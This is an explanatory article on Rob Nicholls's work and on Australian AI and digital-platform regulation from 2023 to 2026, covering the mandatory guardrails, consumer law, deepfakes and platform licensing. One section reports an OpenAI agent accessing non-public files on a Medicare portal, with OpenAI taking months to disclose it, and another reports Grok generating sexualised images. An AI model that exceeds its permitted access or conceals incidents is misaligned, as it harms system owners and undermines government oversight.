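# Rob Nicholls on AI regulation, guardrails and digital competition in Australia

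## Rob Nicholls and Australian AI policy since 2023

Rob Nicholls is an Australian researcher in competition law and regulation at the University of Sydney. He spent the first part of his career on telephone and broadcasting networks, and now writes mostly about AI and digital platforms, which are online services that connect groups of users, such as search engines, social networks and app stores. Since 2023 he has argued, first in a public lecture and then in reports and submissions, about whether Australia needs laws specific to AI or can rely on its existing laws if they are properly enforced. Australian governments have answered that question in several different ways over the same period.

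### Career and interests

Nicholls took his first degree, in electronics and communications engineering, at the University of Birmingham, and later an MA and a PhD at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), according to *Dr Rob Nicholls*, a profile by the legal publisher LexisNexis. His PhD was on the regulation of broadcasting. He then worked for the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law, and for the law firm Webb Henderson. He also spent twelve years advising clients at another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, where he became a partner. During that period, he co-wrote a 2007 study for the mobile operators' trade body on how operators connect their internet-based services to one another, which is listed in UNSW's *Select Publications*. In 2025 he returned to much the same problem as it applies to platforms.

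From 2012 to 2020, Nicholls was Australia's Independent Telecommunications Adjudicator. The adjudicator settled disputes between Telstra, the former state monopoly, and rivals that had to buy access to its network. He was also an academic for most of that time. ANZSOG's *Rob Nicholls*, a profile from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, lists research fellowships on radio spectrum and on competition in financial services, followed by a post at UNSW Business School from September 2015.

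The LexisNexis profile that places him at UNSW is out of date. By December 2024 he was a senior research associate in media and communications at the University of Sydney. The university launched its Centre for AI, Trust and Governance in February 2025 (University of Sydney, *Shaping an ethical AI future*, 2025), and a podcast biography, Ruminants' *Dr Rob Nicholls*, gives him the same rank at the centre. In May 2026 he gave evidence to an inquiry into data centres under the university's name.

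In July 2024 the Association for Data-Driven Marketing and Advertising (ADMA), an industry body, appointed Nicholls its manager of regulatory and policy, a job relevant to anyone reading his work. The role included representing the industry to government on the use of data, according to Mediaweek's *ADMA appoints Dr. Rob Nicholls as manager, regulatory and policy* (2024). It is unclear whether or when he left. A year later Buaya (2025), in *ADMA bolsters AI strategy with new appointment and key survey insights*, reported that ADMA had appointed Sage Kelly as its new regulatory and policy manager, without mentioning Nicholls. *Regulatory spotlight*, on ADMA's own site, also gives Kelly that title. However, an undated online directory entry, The Org's *Rob Nicholls*, lists him at ADMA three days a week alongside his Sydney post, though it leaves him off the organisation chart.

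He probably held the job for about a year and left, though he may have stayed on in another capacity. ADMA's members use personal data and buy advertising from the platforms he wants to regulate, so they have a stake in privacy law, consumer law and how much power the platforms hold over their customers. That interest is relevant to anything he wrote from mid-2024 on, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong.

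### What he has published

Nicholls's first long statement on AI was the 2023 Charles Todd Oration, a telecommunications lecture in which he discussed regulating generative AI through existing law. Most of his other long statements on AI are in the Sydney centre's online collection, which starts in 2025. Of the twenty items in the University of Sydney's *Research Publications and Outputs* in mid-July 2026, he wrote or co-wrote eleven, seven of them alone.

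Nicholls's most ambitious policy paper in this period is a February 2026 report proposing that large platforms should need a licence to operate in Australia. He followed it with a supplement on registration as a simpler first step. He also wrote a journal article with Ian Brown and Chris Marsden on interoperability (the ability of competing services to exchange data or work together), and contributed to joint submissions on disinformation and on the News Bargaining Incentive, a scheme to make large platforms pay towards news. His other subjects include unfair trading practices, free Australian television for Pacific broadcasters, and how data centres affect pollinators. In a submission on New Zealand's competition law, he warned that repealing one section could accidentally expose routine mergers to criminal liability.

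The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 puts security duties on the operators of essential services. In a 2026 submission to a review of the Act, Nicholls pointed out that it doesn't explicitly cover AI services, although Australian healthcare and finance already depend on AI hosted in the United States. To illustrate the risk of hidden dependencies, he cited a June 2021 outage at Akamai, a company that delivers website content from servers close to users, which disabled three of Australia's four major banks for four hours. The outage shows that one foreign supplier can stop essential services, but not that AI suppliers can already do so. He supports that claim with Australia's dependence on them rather than with an incident. He also complained that the Act's four major amendments between 2021 and 2024 responded to events rather than anticipating them, and he makes the same complaint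 about platforms in the licensing report.

The lecture, reports and submissions are the best evidence of what Nicholls thinks, because he argues at length in them. Joint work needs a little care as evidence of his own views, and he is one of five signatories to the News Bargaining Incentive submission. The centre's view is also not necessarily his. When it responded to the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, on data and digital technology in October 2025, the version with named authors listed six of his colleagues but not him. His press articles are lighter and more political. In *Big tech firms like Meta forced to pay for news*, Nicholls (2024) observed that with an election coming, the government would lose no votes by attacking the heads of Meta and the supermarket chains. That interpretation of the government's motives is weak evidence of which rules he prefers.

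### The guardrails proposal, 2023–2024

The policy Nicholls was responding to began in June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. The paper asked whether existing law was enough and suggested a scheme in which duties would increase with risk, with very few for a spam filter and a great many for a surgical robot. The department received more than 500 submissions. In its interim response in January 2024, the government accepted that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harm. It promised to consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses and to leave low-risk uses largely alone.

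In September 2024, the department published a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails, which proposed two ways AI could count as high-risk. The first depended on how the AI was used. A developer or deployer would have to assess how severe and widespread the possible harm might be to people's human rights, physical or mental health and safety, and legal position. They would also have to assess harm to groups and to the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law in the same way. The second covered general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks, regardless of their use. The department reasoned that nobody can foresee everything such a model might do.

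Because that definition sets out principles rather than a list, it can cover uses nobody has thought of yet. But a company has to judge for itself whether its product is covered, and it may judge wrongly.

Ten duties, the mandatory guardrails, would then apply to the organisations that develop or deploy the system:

1. Set up and publish an accountability process, with someone responsible for compliance.
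2. Run a risk management process that identifies risks and reduces them.
3. Protect the system, and manage the quality and origin of its data.
4. Test the model before release and monitor it afterwards.
5. Make sure that people can oversee the system and intervene.
6. Tell users when they are dealing with AI, with a decision AI helped to make or with content it generated.
7. Give people affected by the system a way to challenge its use or its results.
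8. Share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that let outsiders check compliance.
10. Carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the other guardrails, and certify the result.

On the same day, the government issued a voluntary standard with almost the same list. Only the tenth item differed, which was engagement with affected people instead of certification. Companies could therefore start on most of the duties at once, but it was still undecided whether they would have to.

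The department set out three legal options for imposing the guardrails. The first was to amend existing laws one at a time, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and medical devices. This keeps each regulator in the field it knows, but it is slow and risks gaps between sectors and different duties in each. The second was a framework law that would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, with Parliament amending other laws so that existing regulators could enforce them. The definitions would be consistent, but the scheme could reach no further than those regulators' powers. The third was an AI Act covering the whole economy, probably with its own regulator, which would close gaps but overlap somewhat with existing laws. In November 2024 a Senate committee on adopting AI recommended the AI Act.

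The ten duties don't determine which of the three options to choose. A person can think that testing and record-keeping are sensible and still see no need for an AI Act, so agreement with the guardrails is weak evidence of how much new law someone wants.

### The retreat and the return, 2025–2026

The government adopted none of the three options. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission advised it to pause the guardrails until it had finished reviewing existing law for gaps, and to treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort. The National AI Plan, which the government released in December 2025, did not proceed with the guardrails and relied on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to test models and advise on risks. The Australian Government repeated this position in its reply to the Senate committee, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*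 (2026), writing that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and that it would review and adapt them over time.

In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, the legal researchers Bello y Villarino and Fraser criticised the policy as "wait and see". Bello y Villarino also helped write the Sydney centre's submission to the Productivity Commission. Both researchers objected that the plan left courts, agencies, businesses and individuals to work out for themselves how old laws fit a new technology. Light regulation is supposed to give business certainty, but they doubted that a government with so many half-finished reform processes was providing any. They saw some hope in the promised rules on automated decisions by government, which followed the royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare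 recipients.

The second objection is harder for the government to answer. Relying on existing law is coherent if someone finds and fixes the gaps, but otherwise it amounts to postponement.

The government changed direction seven months later, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI and mandatory national standards in a speech on 15 July 2026. A week later, Carolino (2026), in *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care as AI safety priorities*, reported that the government's priorities also included privacy, workplace safety and a framework for automated decisions. The proposed digital duty of care would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps to keep their users safe. Most of these priorities are existing laws or reforms that were already under way, so the standards seem to add to the earlier policy more than replace it. In September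 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet opened a separate consultation, *Getting it right* (2026), on AI training and large data centres.

### The Medicare breach and the proposed regulator

The public did not yet know that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI AI agent (software that carries out a series of actions by itself) had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. The agent reached both public and non-public files but obtained no personal details, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications minor. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response.

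On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator. It would enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company (a developer of the most advanced models) that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, and rapidly notify the government of incidents. These include "misaligned behavior", where a model acts against its developer's intentions (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal*, 2026). The AI Safety Institute would assess models independently, and the regulator could penalise companies that refused assessment.

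The 2024 guardrails would have applied to a bank or hospital that used AI in a high-risk way, while the new standards apply to a small number of developers. Both cover risk management, security and testing. Incident notification is new and responds to OpenAI's three months of silence. But press accounts of the announcement mention no equivalent of the guardrails on telling people about AI decisions or letting them challenge the result. If an automated system wrongly refused someone a loan, that person would still depend on the older laws.

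The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, as The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reported. The government published the recommendations but not the full review. One recommendation was to consider reforming the criminal law, perhaps by adding a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit this offence if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would presumably not have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm, which is hard to prove when the software selected the action. Australia already has a broadly similar offence for foreign bribery.

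The breach is limited evidence against relying on existing law alone. Several Australian AI experts had called for OpenAI's prosecution, but it remains unclear whether the company broke any Australian law. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken none. If it broke none, there is a gap in the criminal law, but that is little evidence of a gap in consumer or privacy law, where the harms and the tests for liability are different.

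As of 20 November 2026, the regulator was still a proposal. The government had not set the size of the penalties or a timetable for legislation, and it planned more consultation before drafting a bill. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked who will be qualified to test the models and investigate the incidents.

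## Using existing law to regulate generative AI

In the Charles Todd Oration in Sydney on 12 October 2023, Nicholls told telecommunications specialists that a new technology seldom needs new laws straight away. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and the government would not announce an AI regulator for another three years. In the published text, *Regulating the New* (2023), he accepted that governments must act quickly when no current tool fits a problem, but he thought such cases were "incredibly rare". He said the logical course is to apply existing laws while a technology is still emerging.

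This claim is only that existing law applies to a harm. The law may still be too slow or too weak to prevent it, and most of the later argument about AI in Australia has been about whether existing law is adequate.

### The risk of acting too early

Australia has previously responded to new communications technology with public ownership. Nicholls's examples were the overland telegraph, the half-nationalised company that held the country's radio patents, and the national broadband network. But a government can only nationalise what is inside its borders, so Australia can't do this with AI models built overseas.

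Companies routinely warn that regulation will stifle innovation. Nicholls admitted that he had drafted such warnings for clients, but he didn't dismiss them. A business knows far more about its own position than the regulator does, so the regulator can't easily tell a rhetorical complaint from a real threat to leave the market.

Nicholls uses MySpace as his example of regulating too early. In 2007 the social network, owned by the large media group News Corporation, was signing up 320,000 users a day and had overtaken Yahoo! as the most visited website in the United States. A regulator who knew some network economics could reasonably have decided that MySpace was becoming a monopoly and begun writing rules to give others access to it, but Facebook overtook MySpace in 2008.

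A general law avoids this mistake because it doesn't name a company or product. A ban on misleading customers, for example, applies to whichever network leads the market. But the MySpace regulator wrongly forecast market power, so the example is a weaker argument against rules on harms that people can already see. It also can't show how often regulators act too early rather than too late.

### How Nicholls would write new rules

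When a government does need new rules, it has to decide how much to leave to businesses. Command-and-control regulation specifies what they must do, while market-based regulation lets them choose the cheapest way to comply. Nicholls thought market-based regulation was more flexible and better for innovation, since a firm can profit from inventing a cheaper way to comply. But it is complicated to design and favours firms that can afford good advisers. It can also fail to deal with externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. Command-and-control rules are easier to understand and enforce, but they cost more to comply with and discourage investment in new technology.

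Nicholls didn't name one approach as best overall. As a generalisation, he thought market-based regulation best suited to sectors where most of the benefit comes from innovation over time, which presumably include generative AI. But several of the harms people fear from AI are externalities. Someone whose face appears in a fake image usually isn't a customer of the company that built the image generator, so competition for customers gives that company little reason to protect them.

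Nicholls, a former regulator, was blunter about co-regulation, in which industry writes its own rules and a regulator can impose binding ones if those fail. Australian telecommunications has worked this way since the 1990s, and he called it "neither fish nor fowl". A regulator can ignore an industry's own rules, as it would a club's, as long as they don't hurt consumers or keep out competitors. When it tries to enforce something, companies reply that their own rules are enough. He noted that the telecommunications ombudsman had just called for direct regulation, and that the head of the industry's regulator had asked whether co-regulation had outlived its usefulness.

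Online safety law is a more favourable example. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry bodies draft codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, can write a binding standard if a code isn't good enough. The commissioner asked for a draft code for search engines to be changed to cover generative AI. The revised code became enforceable in March 2024, according to *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' proposals paper on the mandatory guardrails. The commissioner's power to write the rules herself probably helped secure the changes.

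For new technologies, Nicholls wanted direct regulation that states measurable outcomes and lets businesses decide how to achieve them. He also favoured regulatory co-design, in which regulators, businesses and consumers work out the rules together beforehand. He described a scale of public involvement that runs from informing people, through consulting, involving and collaborating with them, to empowering them to decide. He said energy regulation in Australia effectively requires co-design, and that its absence from telecommunications was a missed opportunity. Co-design takes time, but he expected it to reduce sudden policy reversals.

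The guardrails consultation was nearer the bottom of that scale. The public had four weeks to respond. In Scimex's *Government proposes mandatory rules for high risk AI*, a collection of expert reactions, the psychologist Michael Noetel objected that such a short period favoured well-funded technology companies over civil society.

Nicholls argued that businesses should get predictability in return. They usually ask for certainty, but he thought no regulator could deliver it. The law can treat people in the same circumstances in the same way, which lets a company make a reasonable guess about how a case will end. Predictability also means not changing the rules part way through. Existing law is more predictable because past decisions show how courts read it, though less so when a court has to apply an old phrase to a new kind of product for the first time.

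### Model cards and consumer law

Nicholls's main worked example is the model card, a document in which a developer describes its AI model. OpenAI, Google and Meta were publishing such descriptions in 2023. A card gives the model's name, version, type, inputs and outputs, training data, evaluation measures, limitations and biases. Nicholls thought that people need to know the basis for a chatbot's statement more than why it produced that particular one, and that a card could partly meet this need.

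A card also gives a court something to test. Suppose a developer writes in its card that a model answered 95% of a set of tax questions correctly, when the true figure was 60%. The legal argument then has four steps:

1. The developer publishes the card to promote or explain a commercial product. This is at least "conduct in trade or commerce", the phrase that brings behaviour within the Australian Consumer Law.
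2. The claim about accuracy may also amount to a "representation" about the service. The difference matters because a court can impose a penalty for a false representation, but not under the general ban on misleading conduct.
3. Customers form reasonable expectations of the service from what the developer has published.
4. If the claim is false or misleading, the ACCC or a customer who lost money can sue. Neither has to prove that the developer meant to mislead anyone.

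For financial services, a separate Act offers similar protection. Parliament doesn't have to pass anything new in either case.

Nicholls's approach works best against developers that publish detailed cards and get something wrong. It also gives developers worried about lawsuits some reason to publish less, since Australian law didn't require anyone to publish a card. Courts sometimes treat silence or a half-truth as misleading, but consumer law contains no general duty to describe a model.

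Other harms involve no misleading statement. If a recruiter's AI system marks down applications from women, a rejected applicant has probably never seen the model card. The developer may have listed gender bias among the model's limitations. That warning helps protect the developer from a consumer claim but doesn't help the applicant, who would have to rely on discrimination law and find a way to show how the system treated her application.

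Proof is difficult even when a statement is false. To show that a developer misdescribed its training data, the ACCC has to find out what the data was. Nicholls emphasised this imbalance of knowledge and noted that in telecommunications the ACCC uses record-keeping rules to reduce it. The 2023 argument included no equivalent for AI developers. A lawsuit also usually comes after customers have relied on the false claim, although the threat of one may deter some companies from making it.

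Nicholls was comfortable with disclaimers about hallucination, a chatbot's tendency to present false statements as fact, because he saw "no point trying to regulate that which cannot be changed". A clear warning makes it harder for a user to claim to have been misled. But consumer law also contains guarantees about fitness for purpose, which a company generally can't disclaim, and Nataliya Ilyushina of RMIT University told Scimex that a hallucination could breach them. Nicholls's premise was also too strong, because developers can reduce hallucinations even if they can't eliminate them. A business can also choose not to use a chatbot where one wrong answer would do serious damage.

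### Bullying images and deepfakes

Nicholls wanted an immediate response to only one harm, the use of AI-made images for bullying. Citing the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, he said the problem was less making the image than publishing it on social media, so the remedy was to get the platform to take it down. He also gave Meta some credit for offering free image tools, arguing, without explaining why, that harmful material is easier to remove when people can create harmless material.

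eSafety, the commissioner's office, later reported that complaints from under-18s about digitally altered intimate images had more than doubled. In January 2026 it was investigating Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, for generating sexualised images of people without their consent, including child sexual abuse material, according to the OECD's *Australian Regulator Investigates Grok AI for Generating Sexualized and Exploitative Images* (2026). By then the commissioner was telling companies to build safeguards into "every stage of the product life cycle", Daniel Croft reported for Cyber Daily.

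The lawyer Nicholas Stewart told Lee (2026), in *Grok, deepfakes and the law*, that removing images one at a time is poorly suited to software that makes them in bulk, and that the people responsible may be overseas or impossible to identify. He also said that current laws did not criminalise creating the images. That can only be true for images of adults, since eSafety warns that creating an intimate image of anyone under 18 is illegal, with or without AI. A 2024 federal bill proposed up to six years in prison for sharing sexual deepfakes, but Right Now's *The difficulty with regulating deepfakes* criticised it for leaving unclear whether creating them would be illegal.

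However, existing law also applies before publication. In June 2024 eSafety registered a standard for internet services under the same 2021 Act. It requires certain high-risk generative AI services to assess their risks, filter prompts and outputs, and try to prevent users from generating the worst illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images. The standard supports Nicholls's claim that regulators rarely lack a tool, but weakens his case for concentrating on publication. It only partly addresses bullying, because a cruel fake picture of a classmate may fall well short of that threshold.

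New South Wales legislators decided that they did need a new law for political deepfakes. In March 2026 the state became the second Australian jurisdiction to legislate on them, according to NSW Parliament's *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*. Nicholls appears to have made no further public comment on deepfakes, so it is unclear whether he would still emphasise publication.

### The argument over the guardrails

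When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed the mandatory guardrails in September 2024, it called the current regulatory system "not fit for purpose" in dealing with the distinct risks of AI. It agreed with Nicholls that privacy, consumer and discrimination laws already apply. But it objected that many of these laws bind the business using an AI system, although the developer may be better placed to fix the fault. Many also rest on the assumption that a human made the decision. People harmed by a system often can't get the information they need to prove a case, and regulators mostly act after the damage is done.

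The eighth guardrail would have partly solved the model-card problem. Developers of high-risk systems would have had to tell the organisations deploying them about data sources, capabilities, limitations and risks, which the department compared to a Canadian proposal for compulsory model cards. A developer could no longer have avoided legal trouble by telling these organisations nothing, but the guardrail would not have required it to inform the public. In Scimex, the computer scientist Niusha Shafiabady doubted that the guardrail would be easy to implement, because companies guard their data and methods.

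The department gave a better account of how the law could fail than of cases where it had failed. Many of its examples of harm came from overseas, including a wrongful arrest in the United States after a mistaken face match. These examples show that AI can do damage, but not that Australian regulators had tried their existing powers and found them useless.

In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, thirteen Australian academics (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024) backed the department's diagnosis. They objected that most laws provide a remedy after someone has broken them but do not explicitly require organisations to take steps in advance. They wanted an AI Act and a central body, possibly a temporary one, to keep the scheme current. The government could update the definition of high-risk AI and the content of the guardrails through binding instruments, without a new Act of Parliament each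 time. This partly answers the MySpace objection, since officials could correct a bad definition fairly quickly, but the law would lose some of the predictability that Nicholls valued.

Other critics accepted that some rules might be necessary but found these too broad. Ben Brooks, whose comments appear in the Berkman Klein Center's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), wanted duties tailored to specific AI systems. The University of Sydney warned that treating everything built on a general-purpose model as high-risk would catch low-risk tools such as its own chatbots. This was an institutional response and shouldn't be read as Nicholls's own view.

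The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* that organisations can't properly meet a duty to test AI systems until the government has decided what the tests are for. In criminal justice the aim might be to find discrimination, and in critical infrastructure to check reliability. This argument is close to Nicholls's requirement that rules state measurable outcomes, and it is probably the best of the objections to a single list of duties.

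The think tank also used Robodebt, the unlawful welfare-debt scheme, to argue that AI-specific rules can miss the real fault. The government sent out more than 700,000 debt notices, of which 470,000 were wrong, and the Center blamed poor policy and supervision rather than the software. This is a fair argument against relying on AI law alone, but the example also shows a weakness in existing law. The scheme was unlawful when it began in 2016, yet the government didn't agree to repay the money until 2020.

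Nicholls doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the ten guardrails or on how Parliament should impose them. His closest statement is a February 2025 opinion piece, *Why Aussie businesses don't need to wait for AI regulation*, which he wrote as a regulatory manager at ADMA, the marketing industry body. Nicholls (2025) called existing consumer, privacy, competition and discrimination laws a "solid foundation" and opposed a "rigid, one-size-fits-all framework". He warned that such a framework might "stifle" AI's benefits, the complaint he had joked about in 2023, and that companies might move their AI work offshore to avoid heavy regulation.

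But he thought new regulation was almost certain, and suggested a middle course between the European Union's detailed law and the light approach then planned in the United States. He stressed that rules based on principles are still enforceable. He also advised businesses to set up risk assessments, checks for bias and trained human oversight, all of which resemble items on the government's list. This was advice on voluntary steps, so we can't tell from it whether he wanted a law to require them.

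A year later, Nicholls's emphasis had changed, at least for platforms. In the abstract of his licensing report, published by the University of Sydney, he criticised Australia's "reactive, retrospective enforcement" through general competition and consumer law.

Relying on existing law also requires regulators who can use it. The Productivity Commission, which favoured applying current rules flexibly to AI, said regulators would need the resources and skills to do so. In May 2026 the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, defended dividing the work among existing agencies, arguing that AI would be part of the whole economy, according to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026). The regulator that was announced in November 2026 departed only partly from this approach, since it would supervise only the leading developers.

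### Unfair trading practices

If Australia is to rely on consumer law to regulate generative AI, the gaps in that law matter. An AI shopping assistant might wear down a customer's resistance without saying anything false. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission from consumer advocates on Treasury's consultation on unfair trading practices* (2026) argued, without referring to AI, that bad practices often escape the law because misleading or deceptive conduct has to be proved. A Sydney Law School submission, *Unfair trading practices*, quoted Treasury's statement that consumer law was "generally well adapted" to the risks of AI products.

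The government published a draft bill on unfair trading in February 2026. Consumer advocates complained that it contained no general ban and too many exceptions. The Australian Industry Group, which represents employers, supported action against "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate people's choices) but thought the draft's prohibition was too broad. The bill that reached Parliament on 1 April would add a general prohibition on unfair trading practices, according to the lawyers Hunter and Ta (2026) in *'Don't be a jerk laws' introduced into Parliament*.

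Nicholls commented on the February draft in a submission, *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026). Its abstract mentions "four key concerns" without naming them. The university's catalogue lists "general prohibition" as one of the submission's subjects, but this doesn't show whether he wanted the ban to be wider or narrower.

A ban of this kind could cover some manipulation that involves no false statement. It would probably do little for the rejected job applicant or the person in a fake image, since neither was buying anything. The bill went to a Senate committee on 14 May, and the Law Council of Australia complained in *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) about the short time allowed for comment. If Parliament passes the bill, the new rules will start on 1 July 2027. Until then, a regulator pursuing a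 manipulative chatbot would have to rely on older prohibitions, such as those on misleading and unconscionable conduct.

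## Licensing or registering digital platforms

Banks, broadcasters and telephone networks need a licence in Australia, but social networks and search engines do not. In *Australia's Right to Regulate Technology*, a report dated 4 February 2026, Nicholls (2026) called this "a profound anomaly in Australian administrative law" and proposed licensing platforms to correct it. In 2023 he thought existing law was usually enough to deal with a new technology. In a September 2025 paper for an international competition-law association, Nicholls (2025) described Australia's rules on platform liability as a "patchwork" of overlapping and sometimes contradictory mechanisms.

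The two positions are partly compatible. A law can forbid the right things and still fail because nobody can get the responsible company into court, and most of the licensing report's complaints are about this problem.

### Finding someone to sue

A large platform is usually a group of companies. One might own the software, another sign the contracts with users, and an Australian subsidiary only sell advertising. If a regulator sues, the subsidiary can argue that it doesn't run the service, and the parent can argue that it does nothing in Australia. Nicholls wrote that enforcement agencies had repeatedly faced these arguments, especially where the harm came from an algorithm or from data crossing borders, and that courts spend a lot of public money working out whether they are true.

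Nicholls models his proposal on telecommunications regulation. In a 2026 episode of BarNet Open Law's legal podcast *Ruminants*, he explained that companies selling phone services to the public must join an ombudsman scheme, while those using their own infrastructure need an individual licence with heavier obligations. Content services have only a class licence, a standing set of rules for everyone in the category. He wants to add an individual licence for the largest of them.

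The comparison with other industries is a weak argument by itself. Australia licenses banks largely to protect depositors, and broadcasters partly because radio spectrum is scarce, and neither reason applies to a social network. The case for a licence therefore depends on whether regulators need one to enforce the law against platforms.

### How the licence would work

The government would first decide which platforms need a licence. The report favours thresholds based on risk and importance, which would presumably leave out small companies. On the podcast, Nicholls instead said a company would need a licence if it met both the Telecommunications Act's definition of a content service provider and the Online Safety Act's definition of a social media service. A chatbot with no social features might well fall outside the second definition. The report's abstract calls the issue "critical" for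 AI deployment but doesn't say which AI companies would count as platforms.

Each corporate group would then have a principal entity, a company liable by statute for what its related companies do. Otherwise the group could put forward a subsidiary with very little money and no control over the service. The law would also expressly apply to conduct abroad that has outcomes in Australia. If engineers in California changed an algorithm in a way that harmed users in Perth, the principal entity would be liable.

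The licence conditions would cover risk assessment, adequate resources and systems, transparency and reporting, human review and redress, and continuing fitness to hold a licence. Nicholls took them from financial services and broadcasting. Sanctions would rise in steps to suspension or revocation. Dowling (2026) reported in *Royal commission told US politics and Elon Musk are fuelling online hate* that Nicholls told the royal commission on antisemitism and social cohesion in July 2026 that platforms should face being blocked in Australia. According to Rintoul in *Holocaust jokes 'normalised' on apps but policing tech giants remains tough*, Nicholls also wanted senior technology managers to be personally liable.

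Nicholls relied on the Commonwealth's constitutional powers over telecommunications, corporations, and trade and commerce as authority for such a law, with the external affairs power in support. This looks sound because the corporations power extends to foreign companies and Parliament already regulates telecommunications under these powers.

### What the court cases show

Nicholls's main example of delay is Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. He dates the harm to 2015 and the settlement to 2024. More than half of that delay came before the privacy regulator sued in March 2020. Facebook's American parent then argued that it didn't carry on business in Australia. It lost in the Full Federal Court in 2022, and its High Court appeal ended in March 2023. Meta agreed to a A$50 million payment scheme. A licence might have avoided most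 of the three-year dispute over jurisdiction, but it would not have made the regulator sue sooner.

Parliament has also dealt with part of this problem. The legal publisher Chambers explains that since late 2022 the Privacy Act has covered overseas companies that carry on business in Australia, and that courts interpret this phrase broadly, so it may include a platform with no physical presence there.

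Valve, the American company behind the Steam video-game store, is a worse example for Nicholls because existing law applied to it even though it had no Australian office. The ACCC sued it in 2014 for misleading customers about refunds. Valve argued that it did no business in Australia, and that Australian consumer guarantees didn't apply because its contracts were under Washington State law. The Federal Court rejected both defences in 2016 and imposed a A$3 million penalty, and Valve lost its appeal the next year.

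In the Epic Games cases, the Federal Court found in August 2025 that Apple and Google had misused their market power in running their app stores, although Epic lost on some of its other claims. A related class action against Apple also partly succeeded. These cases also involved a dispute over jurisdiction. In 2021 a judge halted Epic's case against Apple because their contract required disputes to be heard in California, but the Full Court reversed this within months. Most of the remaining time was spent on a very large competition trial, which a licence wouldn't have shortened much.

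On the podcast, Nicholls also cited the eSafety Commissioner's 2024 case over a video of a bishop's stabbing. He said X had argued in that case that it wasn't Twitter and so couldn't be sued, but he seems to have confused two cases. X made that argument, and lost, in separate litigation over a notice about child abuse material. In the stabbing case, X had blocked the video in Australia. The court refused to order its removal worldwide because that went beyond reasonable steps, a defence that a local licensee would also have had.

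These cases are better evidence that existing law is slow than that it fails. None of the companies escaped liability by being foreign. But a judgment like these requires the company to turn up, so we can't learn much from them about companies that ignore Australia altogether. The royal commission provides some evidence about that. X and Telegram did not respond to it, and a man claiming to represent the small network Gab said it would "publish what it likes when it likes", according to ChannelNews' *Social Media Giants Accused Of Ignoring Antisemitism Royal Commission*. However, a company with that attitude probably wouldn't apply for a licence either.

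### Whether other countries license platforms

Nicholls cited laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea as proof that platform licensing is feasible. These laws show that governments can regulate platforms, but none is a general licensing scheme of the kind he proposes.

The EU's Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission designate very large companies as "gatekeepers" with extra obligations. The Digital Services Act similarly lets it designate platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Neither Act requires a platform to get permission before launching, and an older EU directive generally forbids member states from requiring prior authorisation for online services. Britain's Online Safety Act imposes duties directly, while a separate Act lets the competition authority designate firms as having "strategic market status". Japan's government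 designates large platforms, which must then disclose their terms and report each year.

South Korea comes closest to such a scheme. Many online businesses there must report to the government before they operate, and some large foreign ones must appoint a domestic agent. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms from outside the EU to appoint a legal representative there. Both sets of rules are closer to Nicholls's later idea of registration than to a licence. Felstead (2025) explains in *Australia's Proposed Digital Competition Regime* that Australia's proposed competition rules for platforms would depend on designation.

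### The duty of care without a licence

The report's best argument for licence conditions concerns the digital duty of care. Nicholls argued that such a duty remains "an abstract legal principle" until someone can monitor compliance and impose sanctions. A statute might require a platform to take reasonable steps, leaving a court to decide years later what was reasonable. A licence condition could instead require a risk assessment by a set date, and missing that date would be a breach even if nobody had yet been hurt.

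Delia Rickard's independent review of the Online Safety Act recommended introducing a duty of care and considering a licensing scheme. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026) supported the duty in April but rejected licensing, which it called "a significant change to the regulatory landscape across Government". It also rejected a recommendation to consider requiring major platforms to have a local presence. These were two of the three recommendations, out of 67, that it rejected outright. It did agree that major platforms should have a contact point in Australia for serving legal documents.

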